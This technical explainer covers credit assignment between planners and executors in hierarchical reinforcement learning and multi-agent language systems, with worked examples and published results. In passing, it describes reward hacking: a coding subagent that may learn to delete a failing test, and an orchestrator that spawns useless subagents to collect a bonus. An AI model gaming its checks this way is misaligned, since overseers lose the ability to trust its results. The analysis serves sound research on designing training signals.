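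Peng and colleagues compared HiPER with four methods on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's online shopping. PPO is a standard method with a single critic. RLOO and GRPO have no critic and compare several attempts at the same task. GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. The figures are success rates, averaged over three training runs, for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

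| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 71.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER's lead over GiGPO on WebShop with the smaller model is within the variation between training runs, but its other leads are clearer. HiPER did especially well on tasks with several dependent steps. When the task was to find two objects and put both away, the smaller model succeeded 91% of the time with HiPER, compared with 76% with GiGPO and 56% with PPO. The larger model also learned faster with HiPER, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 with PPO and GRPO.

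Some of the gain comes just from writing down subgoals. When PPO used HiPER's three fields, the smaller model's score on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3%. GiGPO's score rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, while GRPO's fell slightly. Because HiPER is built on PPO, the 14-point gap between 81.3% and HiPER's 95.3% is the fairer measure of what separate critics add.

Even that comparison has a problem, because HiPER also penalises the model for every turn on which it writes KEEP. Without this penalty, HiPER scored only 76.6%, which is worse than PPO with the same three fields. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 per turn, it scored between 91% and 95%. Peng and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from keeping one subgoal for the whole task, which would mean only one planning decision per run. But at the best setting of 0.3, twenty turns of KEEP subtract 6 from the reward, and success adds 10.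 A penalty that large may also train the model to finish quickly. Without a test of PPO with the same penalty, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from dividing the credit.

When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a critic a third of its size, its overall score on ALFWorld fell from 95% to 88%. The largest drop was on the two-object task, from 91% to 39%. With a smaller critic, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by only about one percentage point overall and seven on the two-object task.

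### Trading noise for bias

A critic removes noise from the training signal, but its own errors add bias. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this tradeoff when the final reward is mixed with a more local signal. The paper's local signal comes from subagents' requests for help rather than from a critic, but the formula applies to both.

In their system, a subagent that gets stuck can pause and ask the orchestrator for a different task, more information, other tools or more time. In training, a language model reads the request and what led up to it, and decides whether the orchestrator's earlier decision was at fault. If it was, the model writes a hint, and the orchestrator is trained to act more like a copy of itself that has seen the hint. In one run, the orchestrator had to find the postal code with the lowest crime rate. It already had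 figures for 18 areas and sent a subagent to look up the other 12, but didn't pass on the 18, so the subagent had to stop and ask for them. The run eventually succeeded, so the final reward would have reinforced the careless instruction, but the hint was to include the figures next time.

The hints depend on less of the run than the final reward does, so they contain less luck. But they could be wrong in a consistent direction, for example if subagents tend to ask for better instructions after making their own mistakes. The expected squared error of the combined signal is

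error = (1 − α)² × V_R + α² × V_P + α² × b²,

where α is the share of weight on the local signal, V_R is the variance of the final reward's signal, V_P is the variance of the local signal, and b is the local signal's bias. The error is smallest when

α = V_R / (V_R + V_P + b²).

Suppose noise throws the final reward off by 40 points in a typical run, so V_R is 1,600. The local signal has 10 points of noise but is on average 20 points too high, so V_P is 100 and b² is 400. The best share for the local signal is 1,600 / 2,100, or 76%. If the developer averages each signal over 100 runs, both variances shrink by a factor of 100 but the bias stays the same, so the best share drops to about 4%. The table gives the typical error in points.

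| Weight on the local signal | One run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.0 |
| 4% | 38 | 3.9 |
| 76% | 20 | 15 |
| All | 22 | 20 |

A biased critic is therefore most useful when data is scarce. Noise partly averages out over a long training run, so a weight on the critic that looks best for a single update may be much too high for the whole run. A developer could start with a high weight and lower it as more ratings come in.

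The formula also assumes that the final reward is unbiased and that the two signals' errors are uncorrelated. If a broken tool both ruins the report and prompts a misguided request for help, the errors are correlated, and mixing the signals removes less noise.

Feng and colleagues tested the mixture with a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator on GAIA2, a benchmark of digital-assistant tasks in simulated apps. The orchestrator succeeded at 43.8% of tasks after training on examples. Adding either the final reward or the hints raised this to 46.1%, and adding both raised it to 49.2%. A mixture weight of 1 worked best, while at least one of the other two settings, 0.5 and 2, did slightly worse than leaving the hints out. The test has only 128 tasks, so that shortfall is about two tasks.

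### When the planner finds the critic's mistakes

The formula treats the critic's bias as fixed, but the bias can grow when a planner searches for high scores. Suppose a planner chooses among 100 subgoals that each have a true value of 50%, and the critic's scores are right on average, with a typical error of ten points. The planner will pick the subgoal with the highest score, which will be about 75%. If it searches through 1,000 subgoals, the highest score will be about 82%. The chosen subgoal's true value is still 50%, so the wider search only raises the critic's overestimate from about 25 points to about 32.

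The errors are also larger for unfamiliar subgoals, because the critic has no examples of them to learn from. Agia and colleagues warn that a skill's critic can give falsely high scores in situations that were absent from the skill's training. A planner that searches for high scores will tend to find such cases.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) give a clear demonstration in *Mind the Gap*. They started with LeWorldModel, a small model that compresses camera images and predicts how they will change after an action. Its planner tries many action sequences in the model and carries out the one predicted to end closest to the goal. Caselli and colleagues added a higher level that searches for subgoals in the same way, and left the original planner unchanged as the executor. The higher level scores subgoals by predicted distance to the goal rather than with a trained critic, but a planner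 can exploit either kind of score.

They tested the system on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, with goals 50 steps away. To check the executor, they also gave it subgoals taken from the true future states in a recorded demonstration.

| Source of subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True future states | 73.3% |
| No subgoals (original planner) | 52.7% |
| Unrestricted search | 38.7% |
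| Search near recorded behaviour | 48.7% |
| Search near recorded behaviour, keeping the first set of subgoals | 64.0% |

The executor did well with good subgoals, so most of the fault lay with the subgoals the search produced, which were worse than having none. The 73.3% comes from a separate diagnostic test, while the other figures are the best from a range of settings, so the direction of the 35-point gap is more certain than its size.

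Caselli and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions were from the true states at each of a plan's two stages. For the recorded actions, the error was 0.08 at the first stage and 0.22 at the second. For the actions the search selected, it was 0.35 and 0.01. The search had found plans that seemed to end almost perfectly but passed through a poor first subgoal, which was the one the executor had to pursue.

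Their remedy was to keep the search close to action sequences from the training data, where the model's predictions are more reliable. When the system kept its first set of subgoals throughout, this restriction alone raised success from 42% to 64%. For goals 75 steps away, choosing new subgoals along the way worked better, and the restricted search then succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the unrestricted search and 18% for the original planner. The restriction made less difference on a second task, moving a cube. A planner that stays near recorded behaviour also can't discover a very different plan that works better.

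### Rejecting impossible subgoals

Another remedy leaves the planner free to propose anything and filters out the subgoals that the executor can't reach. Zhao and colleagues studied this in a simple game where an agent crosses a grid with lava to collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. Their planner used a generative model to propose future situations as subgoals. About 3% of these couldn't exist in the game. Another 5% could exist but were out of reach, such as a situation without the sword when the agent already had it and couldn't drop it. A single impossible subgoal can ruin the whole chain, and if a planner draws five subgoals at random from this generator, the chance that at least one is impossible is about one in three.

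With hindsight relabelling, a critic learns mostly from places the agent reached, so its training data contains few or no impossible subgoals. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate evaluator on a wider mixture, with half of the subgoals from the same run, a quarter from other runs of the same task, and a quarter from the planner's generator.

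The evaluator predicts how many steps the agent needs to reach a subgoal. Its training rule is

steps from here = 1 + steps from the next situation,

with 0 steps if the agent has reached the subgoal and infinitely many if the game ends first. For an impossible subgoal, no run ever supplies the 0, so each update pushes the prediction higher. The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps, so the same prediction can answer whether the agent will arrive within one step or within ten. It learns by watching the agent, without any change to the planner or its generator.

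Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to several existing agents, including two that plan with subgoals. Those agents chose impossible subgoals much less often and did better on tasks they hadn't trained on. Both effects held across 20 training runs.

The evaluator rejects subgoals only for being unreachable, so it would accept the 2021 articles in the semiconductor example. It can also wrongly reject a difficult subgoal. The executor then never attempts it, so no successful run can correct the mistake. Trying a small share of rejected subgoals would guard against this. The evaluator also needs a test of whether the agent has reached a subgoal, which a game supplies but a research report usually doesn't.

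Some extra runs are still necessary to find out whether a critic is right. Zhang's survey treats a critic's scores as predictions, not measurements of credit, until a developer has checked them against actual outcomes. This check takes far fewer runs than measuring every subgoal, because the developer can pool different subgoals with similar scores. Suppose the critic gives each of 50 subgoals an 80% chance of success, and the executor attempts each one once. If the critic is right, the overall success rate should be within about 11 points of 80% in most such checks. A result of 60% would show that its scores are too high. The sample should come from the subgoals the planner actually chooses, since a critic can be accurate on random subgoals and still be wrong about the ones a search selects.

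## What happens to earlier feedback when the executor changes?

A subgoal critic learns from stored runs, which show only what the executor could do at the time. If the executor is still training, it may have improved since, so an old failure can count against the planner for choosing a subgoal that the executor could now reach.

Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because the same decision in the same situation no longer has the same results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it as a major difficulty in training several levels at once. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) compares it to a manager and a worker working together while the meaning of their shared vocabulary keeps changing.

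In this invented example, a robot has to stop at a lift six metres down a corridor. The planner sets a distance, and the executor takes five equal steps. Early in training, the executor covered half the distance the planner set. It now covers three quarters, and by the end of training it will cover the full distance.

| Planner asks for | Early executor stops at | Current executor stops at | Fully trained executor stops at |
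|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m (lift) |
| 8 m | 4 m | 6 m (lift) | 8 m |
| 12 m | 6 m (lift) | 9 m | 12 m |

The early records show 6 m failing and 12 m succeeding. A planner that relies on them will send the fully trained robot six metres past the lift. Old records can therefore lead to undeserved credit as well as undeserved blame.

Robot runs are slow to collect, so many methods store every run and train on it repeatedly. Two methods from 2017 and 2018 keep the stored runs but rewrite the subgoals in them.

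### HIRO: which subgoal explains the old actions?

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which looks for the subgoal that would make the current executor act as the old one did. In the early run, for example, the planner asked for 6 m and the executor took five steps of 0.6 m, so HIRO would look for a subgoal that would make the current executor take those same steps.

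1. HIRO draws up ten candidate subgoals: the original one, the place the robot reached, and eight random ones near that place.
2. For each candidate, it calculates the steps that the current executor would take.
3. It compares them with the recorded steps and keeps the candidate with the smallest mismatch:

mismatch(g) = Σ (recorded step − current executor's step under subgoal g)².

| Candidate | Current executor's steps | Mismatch |
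|---|---|---|
| 6 m (original subgoal) | 0.9 m | 0.45 |
| 3 m (place reached) | 0.45 m | 0.11 |
| 4 m (a random candidate) | 0.6 m | 0 |

In the rewritten record, the planner asks for 4 m and the robot stops at 3 m, as it would with the current executor. The failure now counts against 4 m instead of 6 m. If HIRO does the same with the early run that reached the lift, the credit moves from 12 m to 8 m, the distance that currently works. HIRO has to rewrite the records each time the executor improves.

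Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. In Ant Push, the robot had to move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a gap and walk across. The best policies found in ten million training steps succeeded 92% of the time on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall. Training on the old records without rewriting them worked quite well on easier tasks but clearly worse on these two. Training the executor first and then freezing it, which avoids the problem, worked better on a simple gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks.

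The same idea could work for language models. A developer could calculate which instruction would make the current subagent most likely to write the searches in an old log. But the log might contain thousands of tokens, and there might be no instruction that would make the subagent likely to write them.

In *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) point out a drawback of HIRO's rewriting. Once the record about 6 m has become a record about 4 m, it no longer provides direct evidence about 6 m. This removes the outdated blame, but the planner still has to decide whether to ask for 6 m, and the record can now affect its estimate for 6 m only indirectly, through what the network learns about other subgoals.

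### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: what if the executor were perfect?

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduces Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which uses a simpler replacement, swapping the recorded subgoal for the position the robot actually reached. The early run that aimed for 6 m becomes a run in which the planner set a subgoal of 3 m and the executor reached it, as if the executor were perfect.

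The planner's reward is −1 for each subgoal that leaves the task unfinished and 0 for one that completes it. The planner therefore gets −1 for the run that stopped at 3 m. This penalty is for using up a move and would be the same with a perfect executor. The early run that had a 12 m subgoal and reached the lift is now recorded as having a 6 m subgoal and a reward of 0. The planner can therefore learn that 6 m is the right subgoal before the executor can cover that distance on request.

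This rewriting goes too far because it removes all blame for the executor's shortfalls. As with the hindsight relabelling described earlier, the critic's training data contains no impossible subgoals, so nothing would correct a high score for a subgoal 50 m away.

HAC therefore also tests some subgoals. The executor normally adds random noise to its actions to explore, but during a test it acts without noise. If it still misses, the planner gets a penalty of −H, where H is the number of steps the executor had, and this time the record keeps the original subgoal. In the corridor H is 5 and every test of 50 m fails, so the estimated value of 50 m falls to −5. A subgoal that a perfect executor could reach but the current one can't gets a mixture of both kinds of record. Suppose that for every failed test, the critic gets nine rewritten records in which 6 m earned 0. Its estimate for 6 m then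 settles at −0.5, which only mildly discourages the planner from choosing it.

Levy and colleagues tested 30% of subgoals in their robot experiments and compared this with two alternatives. Without any tests, the planner always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. When it was penalized for every miss, including those under noisy execution, it also did worse than with 30% testing, probably because it learned to choose overly cautious subgoals close to the robot. This suggests that, in general, a planner penalized for the executor's random exploration learns to plan around noise that won't be there after training.

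HAC with two levels did much better than HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. Levy and colleagues suggest that HIRO's planner may have to wait for the executor to settle, because HIRO estimates the value of subgoals under the current executor. But HAC also relabelled each level's own goal in hindsight, which gave both levels more examples of success. HIRO did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of HAC's lead came from its different way of rewriting subgoals.

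The test results can also go out of date. If the executor failed a 6 m test last week, that result keeps its −5 even after the executor has learned to cover the distance. Gürtler and colleagues note that testing brings back some of the non-stationarity that the rewriting removed.

A more serious limitation is that HAC needs a reward that depends only on where the robot ends up. Suppose the early executor reached the lift but knocked over two plants on the way. A perfect executor might have arrived without touching them, so a record that subtracts points for the plants doesn't describe perfect execution. Levy and colleagues state this requirement, and Liu and Jing centre their objection on it, arguing that two runs ending in the same place aren't interchangeable if one executor collects a reward of 1 on the way and the other collects 10. Research agents have the same problem. Two subagents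 may return the same supply figure, one after reading an official report and the other after guessing.

When the executor arrives also matters. If the lift leaves after eight seconds, an executor that takes ten seconds early in training misses it, while one that takes five later in training catches it, although both reach the same spot. Gürtler and colleagues prove that HAC's rewriting gives the planner stable data when the subgoal describes the whole situation, but that this can fail when the subgoal covers only the robot and other things move independently. They have the planner specify when to arrive as well as where, and the executor keeps control until that time, however fast it has become.

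Like the over-forgiving judge described earlier, HAC values plans as if a perfect executor would carry them out. It relies on the tests to correct this mistake. If the executor never becomes perfect, the planner may keep favouring ambitious plans that the executor can't carry out.

### Judging the original subgoal under the current executor

Liu and Jing's method, Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping (HTB), evaluates any chosen subgoal without assuming that the executor is perfect. It relies on the fact that records of single steps stay valid. If the robot was at 1.2 m, moved 1.2 m and arrived at 2.4 m, that is true whichever executor made the move and whatever the planner had asked for.

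HTB builds the value of a subgoal out of such steps. Let V_t(s, g) be the expected reward from situation s when the executor will pursue subgoal g for another t steps before the planner chooses again. Let Q_t(s, g, a) be the same quantity when the next action is a. Then

Q_t(s, g, a) = expected value of [reward for this step + V_{t−1}(next situation, g)]

V_t(s, g) = Q_t(s, g, the current executor's action).

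On the last step, when t is 1, the value of the planner's next choice, slightly discounted for delay, replaces V_{t−1}. The formulas need the countdown t because a subgoal with five steps left can be worth much more than the same subgoal with one step left.

To judge a subgoal of 6 m, HTB follows the current executor's steps of 0.9 m and ends at 4.5 m, short of the lift. Once the executor has learned to take steps of 1.2 m, the same calculation ends at the lift. The early run in which the planner set a subgoal of 12 m consisted of steps of that length, so it can now help to show that 6 m is a good subgoal. This works only if the stored runs include actions like those the executor now takes. Otherwise, the network has to extrapolate.

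A long chain of estimates also accumulates errors. HTB therefore combines these one-step updates with longer ones that add up the actual rewards in a stored run until the planner's next decision. The longer updates can use HIRO's rewriting, and they had 95% of the weight in the main experiments.

The table gives success rates with that weight. Liu and Jing trained each method five times on the two ant tasks and eight times on Reacher, a goal-reaching task. Both methods rewrote subgoals on the ant tasks, but neither did on Reacher.

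| Task | HIRO | HTB | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 9.6% | 32.8% | 23.2 (8.8 to 39.2) |
| Ant Push | 0.0% | 14.0% | 14.0 (0.0 to 32.4) |
| Reacher, reward only at the goal | 76.0% | 96.1% | 20.1 (2.5 to 42.1) |

The gain on Ant Fall is probably real, but the HIRO scores are much lower than the 66% and 92% that Nachum and colleagues reported for tasks with the same names after the same number of steps. Differences in set-up or scoring may explain the gap. Either way, the experiment shows that HTB beats Liu and Jing's own version of HIRO, which is weaker evidence for HTB than a win over HIRO at its best would be.

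Their ablations are more informative because they change one part of the same system. On Ant Fall, giving the one-step updates 5% of the weight instead of none raised success by 19 points with rewriting and 20 without it, so a little direct feedback on the original subgoal seems to help. But on Reacher, success was already 95.4% with the longer updates alone, and the one-step updates added almost nothing.

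Rewriting subgoals sometimes did a lot of harm. When HTB used it on the Reacher task in the table, success fell from 96% to 32%. On the Reacher tasks, 60 of 64 settings did better without rewriting, while on the ant tasks the effect depended on how much weight the longer updates had. Liu and Jing also found that only 28% of records kept their original subgoal after rewriting, so the loss of direct verdicts they object to is common in practice.

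### Do preferences avoid the problem?

Rewards from old runs go out of date, so some researchers have tried training the planner on preferences instead. *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) compares two sequences of subgoals and labels one as better. A reward model learns from these labels, and its scores replace the rewards in the stored records. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later method, DIPPER, which trains the planner directly on the labels, without a reward model.

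Both methods use a program instead of people to label the preferences. The PIPER paper says that collecting enough human preferences is impractical. After each subgoal, the program checks whether the executor has ended up close enough to the final goal, and it labels the sequence that passes more often as the preferred one. Both papers argue that these labels don't depend on the executor's changing behaviour. The DIPPER paper's reason is that the labels depend only on the states reached.

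But the executor determines which states the robot reaches. In the corridor, the early executor reaches the lift when the planner sets a 12 m subgoal and stops short when it sets a 6 m subgoal, so the labelling rule marks 12 m as better. With the fully trained executor, the same rule would mark 6 m as better. The old label remains correct about the old pair of runs, but it is no longer a good guide to which subgoal to choose.

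PIPER replaces the reward in each stored record but keeps the place where the old executor ended up, so the planner still learns from outdated destinations. The paper says its new rewards eliminate the usual non-stationarity, but it also describes the learned reward model as non-stationary, and PIPER updates that model slowly to keep training stable.

A preference label can go out of date only if the winner of the comparison depends on the executor. In the running example, plan A beats plan B with both a careful executor and a careless one, so an old label that favours A is still useful. A label could avoid depending on the executor by comparing only places, for instance by rating 6 m as better than 3 m. But the planner would then need some other way to learn which subgoal gets the robot there.

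DIPPER still beat the other methods by up to 40% on three harder robot tasks (pick and place, pushing, and a simulated kitchen), although HAC and two others did better in an easier maze. DIPPER also discourages subgoals that the current executor handles much worse than a better-trained one would, and it did worse without this feature. Its gains may therefore come partly from more realistic subgoals and partly from more stable training, even if the labels still depend on the executor.

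As evidence that DIPPER reduces non-stationarity, Singh and colleagues report that the executor ended up closer to its subgoals than it did with other methods. This shows that the planner chose reachable subgoals, but a planner that set subgoals a trivially short move away would also score well. A more direct test would rerun old pairs of subgoal sequences with a later executor and count how many labels change.

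### What an old human rating still tells a developer

A person's rating of a finished report still applies to that report after the executor changes, but it may no longer be a fair rating of the plan. If half of a report on 2025 chip supplies is about 2021, that report will still be bad next year, but next year's subagent might write a good one from the same instruction.

Suppose raters compared reports from plan B and the ambitious plan while the executor was always careless. Plan B succeeded 40% of the time and the ambitious plan 20%, and when only one of the two reports was good, it came from plan B in 73% of cases. With an executor that is always careful, plan B succeeds 60% of the time and the ambitious plan 95%, and when only one report is good, it comes from the ambitious plan in 93% of cases. A planner trained on the old preferences would still learn to choose plan B, which is now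 the worse plan, even if every rater judged correctly.

A reward model that learned to score plans from these ratings will therefore go out of date as the executor improves. If it learned to score reports instead, a developer can have the new executor carry out the old plans and use the same model to score the new reports. Most of the human work stays useful, because only the record of which report each plan produces needs replacing. To make this possible, the developer has to store the plan, the report and the executor version with each rating.

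Even a model that scores reports will eventually become unreliable. A better executor may write reports unlike any that people have rated, or make subtler mistakes that don't appear in the rated reports. People's standards may also rise as the system improves, so "good" may mean something different in later ratings. Having people rate a few of the new executor's reports alongside some old ones would help reveal both problems.

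### Re-running, re-weighting or discarding old records

Suppose the executor was careful in half of its runs when the records were made and is now careful in 90%. The ambitious plan's success rate has risen from 57.5% to 87.5%, and plan A's from 70% to 86%. The old records still favour plan A, although the ambitious plan is now better, and collecting more records from the earlier executor wouldn't help.

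Re-running both plans with the new executor gives unbiased estimates. For the ambitious plan, the old records are 30 points too low however many there are, while the average of two new runs has a typical error of 23 points. Telling the two plans apart would take thousands of runs because they now differ by only 1.5 points, but with a gap that small, it matters little which one the planner chooses.

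Re-weighting keeps the old records but counts them differently. Each gets the weight

w = probability that the new executor acts as recorded / probability that the old executor did.

Careful runs get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and careless ones 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. For the ambitious plan, this gives 0.5 × 1.8 × 95% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20% = 87.5%, which is exactly right. The weighted estimate is noisier, because the heavily weighted records dominate the average, and 100 old records are only about as informative as 61 new ones.

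The noise grows quickly with the length of the run, because the weights for successive actions multiply. If a run contains ten independent choices of this kind, 100 old records are worth less than one new run. Nachum and colleagues tried re-weighting before they settled on rewriting subgoals, and found it unbiased but too noisy to work well. Re-weighting also can't account for behaviour that the old executor never showed. If the old subagents couldn't open PDF files, no weighting of their runs will show what happens when the new ones can.

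Discarding old records is the simplest option, and common methods for language models, including GRPO, come close to it by training mainly on fresh runs. This removes outdated evidence but also much that is still useful. In the example, the old records' ranking of plan A above the ambitious plan stays correct until the executor is careful in about 86% of its runs, so discarding them after every small improvement would waste a lot of data. When people provide the scores, discarding the whole record also wastes their ratings of the reports.

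After each substantial change to the executor, a developer can re-run a small random sample of old plans to check whether the old records are still useful. If the success rates have barely changed, the records are probably safe to keep. If they have changed a lot for some kinds of plan, the developer can re-run those plans or discard their records, and keep the rest.

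## Should the planner and the executor be trained on the same outcome?

The simplest way to train the planner and the executor is to reward both on the final result, but a bad report then counts against a subagent even if its search was fine. Developers have tried to improve on this in four ways: giving each level its own reward, freezing one level, training the two in turn, or training them together and having a judge divide the credit.

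### Rewarding the executor for following instructions

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a chain of managers in which each manager sets tasks for the one below. Under its principle of "reward hiding", a manager rewards its sub-manager only for completing the assigned task. The sub-manager earns its reward even if setting that task was a mistake. It earns nothing if it fails at the task but happens to achieve the manager's own goal.

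For a planner and an executor, this means the executor is rewarded for reaching the subgoal, and only the planner is rewarded for the outcome. The executor can therefore become competent before the system has completed a whole task.

Dayan and Hinton also kept the executor's mistakes from affecting the planner's training, by updating a manager's estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered. On its own, this rule has the same weakness as the judge who throws out careless runs, because the manager rates a difficult order only by the runs in which it was carried out.

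Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a 32-by-32 maze, which they divided into quarters, and then divided those quarters again. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring area or a search of the current one. The system was slower than ordinary one-level learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but it later found the goal much faster. The pattern was similar after the goal moved. They warn that they had made little effort to tune the settings.

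The lower levels had also learned moves that didn't help reach the current goal. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that this can be very inefficient, because an executor has to master every subgoal its planner sets, including pointless ones. They expect the method to be more useful when tasks change, since the extra skills may then be needed.

Later feudal systems kept the separation. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a manager might direct a worker to one of three objects, and the worker's reward rises as it gets closer. The worker can calculate this reward itself, so only the manager's reward has to come from outside. If that outside reward is a user's rating, the developer needs ratings only for the planner.

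*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes how FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system, trains its manager. The manager's instruction, g, is a direction in which the situation should change. Its update is

∇ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t) × (Q − V),

where s_{t+c} − s_t is the change that actually happened over the next c steps, cos measures how closely it matches the instruction, and Q − V is the manager's advantage. If things went better than expected, the manager learns to ask for the change that happened, even if it had asked for something else. Like Hierarchical Actor-Critic, this gives credit for where the executor went instead of where the planner sent it.

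### When obedience is the wrong standard

Suppose a planner tells a subagent to "research the semiconductor shortage," and the subagent writes a thorough report on the 2021 car-chip crisis when the user wanted something else. The subagent has followed its instruction, so reward hiding would give it full reward and leave the planner with the bad rating. This is useful for training the planner, because vague instructions then lead to bad reports, whereas a subagent that guessed what the user wanted would have hidden the problem with the instruction.

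But the same rule teaches the executor never to use its own judgement. Whether that matters depends on how often instructions are wrong and how well the executor can recognize when they are. In this invented example, the success rates depend on whether the executor follows its instruction.

| | Follows it | Departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Good instruction | 90% | 50% |
| Bad instruction | 10% | 60% |

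Suppose the executor recognises 70% of bad instructions but mistakes 10% of good ones for bad. Letting it depart from instructions it distrusts gains 35 points when the instruction is bad (70% of 50) and loses 4 when it is good (10% of 40). Strict obedience is therefore better only if fewer than about one in ten instructions are bad. Early in training, when the planner makes many mistakes, an executor that always obeys may help the planner learn while giving the user worse results.

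An executor rewarded only for following the planner's instructions also has no incentive to respect requirements the instructions leave out. For example, a coding subagent rewarded only for making a failing test pass may learn to delete the test.

MAXQ, a later method, lets a programmer write a more detailed reward for each level. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes how the programmer gives every subtask a condition for ending and a local reward. Dietterich proves that MAXQ's learning method reaches a "recursively optimal" policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best one given how the subtasks below it behave. He writes that the feudal algorithm doesn't converge to any well-defined optimal policy.

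A recursively optimal policy can be poor overall. Suppose a robot's subtask is to leave a room with two doors. It learns to use the nearer door, even if the other opens beside the lift it needs to reach. The programmer can fix this by giving a larger reward for leaving through the better door, but has to guess how much larger. Dietterich notes that the problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one way. But a language agent's subtask, such as "find published 2025 supply figures", can end with a sourced table or with one doubtful number. If both earn the same reward, the planner will get poor material to work with.

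Dietterich also describes a "hierarchical credit assignment problem", which can arise when a level ignores part of the situation. If the level that steers a robot ignores the battery, it can't learn anything useful from a penalty for a flat battery. One solution is to split the reward and send each part to the level responsible for it. The steering level loses a point for each step it takes, and the planner receives the battery penalty because it could have ordered a recharge.

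This divides blame well when a developer knows in advance which level controls each kind of loss. In a research agent, the developer could penalize the planner for creating 30 subagents and penalize a subagent for making up a citation. The method doesn't work with a single rating of "bad", because the developer can't separate it into parts for each level.

### Freezing the subagents in Kimi K2.5

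The Kimi Team kept the outcome as the main reward but trained only the orchestrator on it. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier point in training. *Kimi K2.5* cites both the ambiguity over credit and the instability of training both levels at once as reasons for freezing them. When a subagent returns a report, the training method treats it as an observation from the environment, like a web page. Training uses the orchestrator's actions before and after it receives the report, but not the subagent's searches.

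The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

The reward combines a score for the final result (r_perf) with two bonuses, one for creating subagents (r_parallel) and one for the share of subtasks they complete (r_finish). Each bonus is meant to prevent a particular failure.

The Kimi Team calls one of these failures "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator stops delegating. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time when it works alone and 50% when it first delegates, because it hasn't learned to write good instructions. If it is rewarded only for the result, training will steer it away from delegation before it learns to delegate well, which would succeed 75% of the time. A 20-point bonus for creating subagents raises the value of early delegation from 50 to 70, above the 60 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

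That bonus can cause the other failure, "spurious parallelism". An orchestrator could do all the work itself, create many subagents with nothing useful to do, and collect 60 plus 20. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to discourage this by favouring subtasks that subagents can complete, but an orchestrator can still earn it with trivial ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ therefore shrink to zero during training, so only the result counts by the end.

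The Kimi Team also limits the length of a run in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If three subagents take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the group adds 40. If they take 20 each, it adds only 20, although the total work is the same. Extra subagents reduce the count only if they shorten the longest branch.

In the Kimi Team's tests on broad searches, the swarm raised the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong items, from 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Zhang's survey of work on teams of agents calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, with up to 100 subagents in K2.5 and 300 in its successor, K2.6. These results support delegation, but the comparison is with an agent working alone, so they don't show that freezing the subagents was better than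 training them.

When the subagent is frozen, only the orchestrator learns, but the subagent's mistakes still lower the orchestrator's reward. A low reward therefore doesn't show which level was at fault, and a developer who blames the planning may be wrong.

Freezing the executor also keeps old runs from going out of date, and it is the only option when the executor belongs to another company, as when EAGLET's planner worked with GPT-5. The drawback is a lower ceiling on performance, which is 70% instead of 90% in the running example.

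### Training the two levels in turn

If both levels need to improve, a developer can freeze each of them for part of the training. Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, did this with a research agent. The executor trained first, with the planner frozen, and then the planner trained with the executor frozen. Both rewards depend mainly on whether the answer is correct:

executor's reward = 0.7 × (correct answer) + 0.2 × (proper tool use) + 0.1 × (correct format)

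planner's reward = 0.7 × (correct final answer) + 0.2 × (correct first answer) + 0.05 × (sensible decision about revising) + 0.05 × (correct format).

The planner may revise its plan once. If the format is correct, a plan that works immediately earns a reward of 1, and a plan that fails but leads to a successful revision earns 0.8. The planner and executor therefore train on nearly the same outcome, but at different times, so neither has to adjust to changes in the other while it trains.

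The planner's reward rose more slowly than the executor's. Qiao and colleagues think this is because the planner affects the answer only through the executor, which makes the planner's feedback indirect and unstable. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which the choice of plan accounted for only about 4% of the variation in outcomes.

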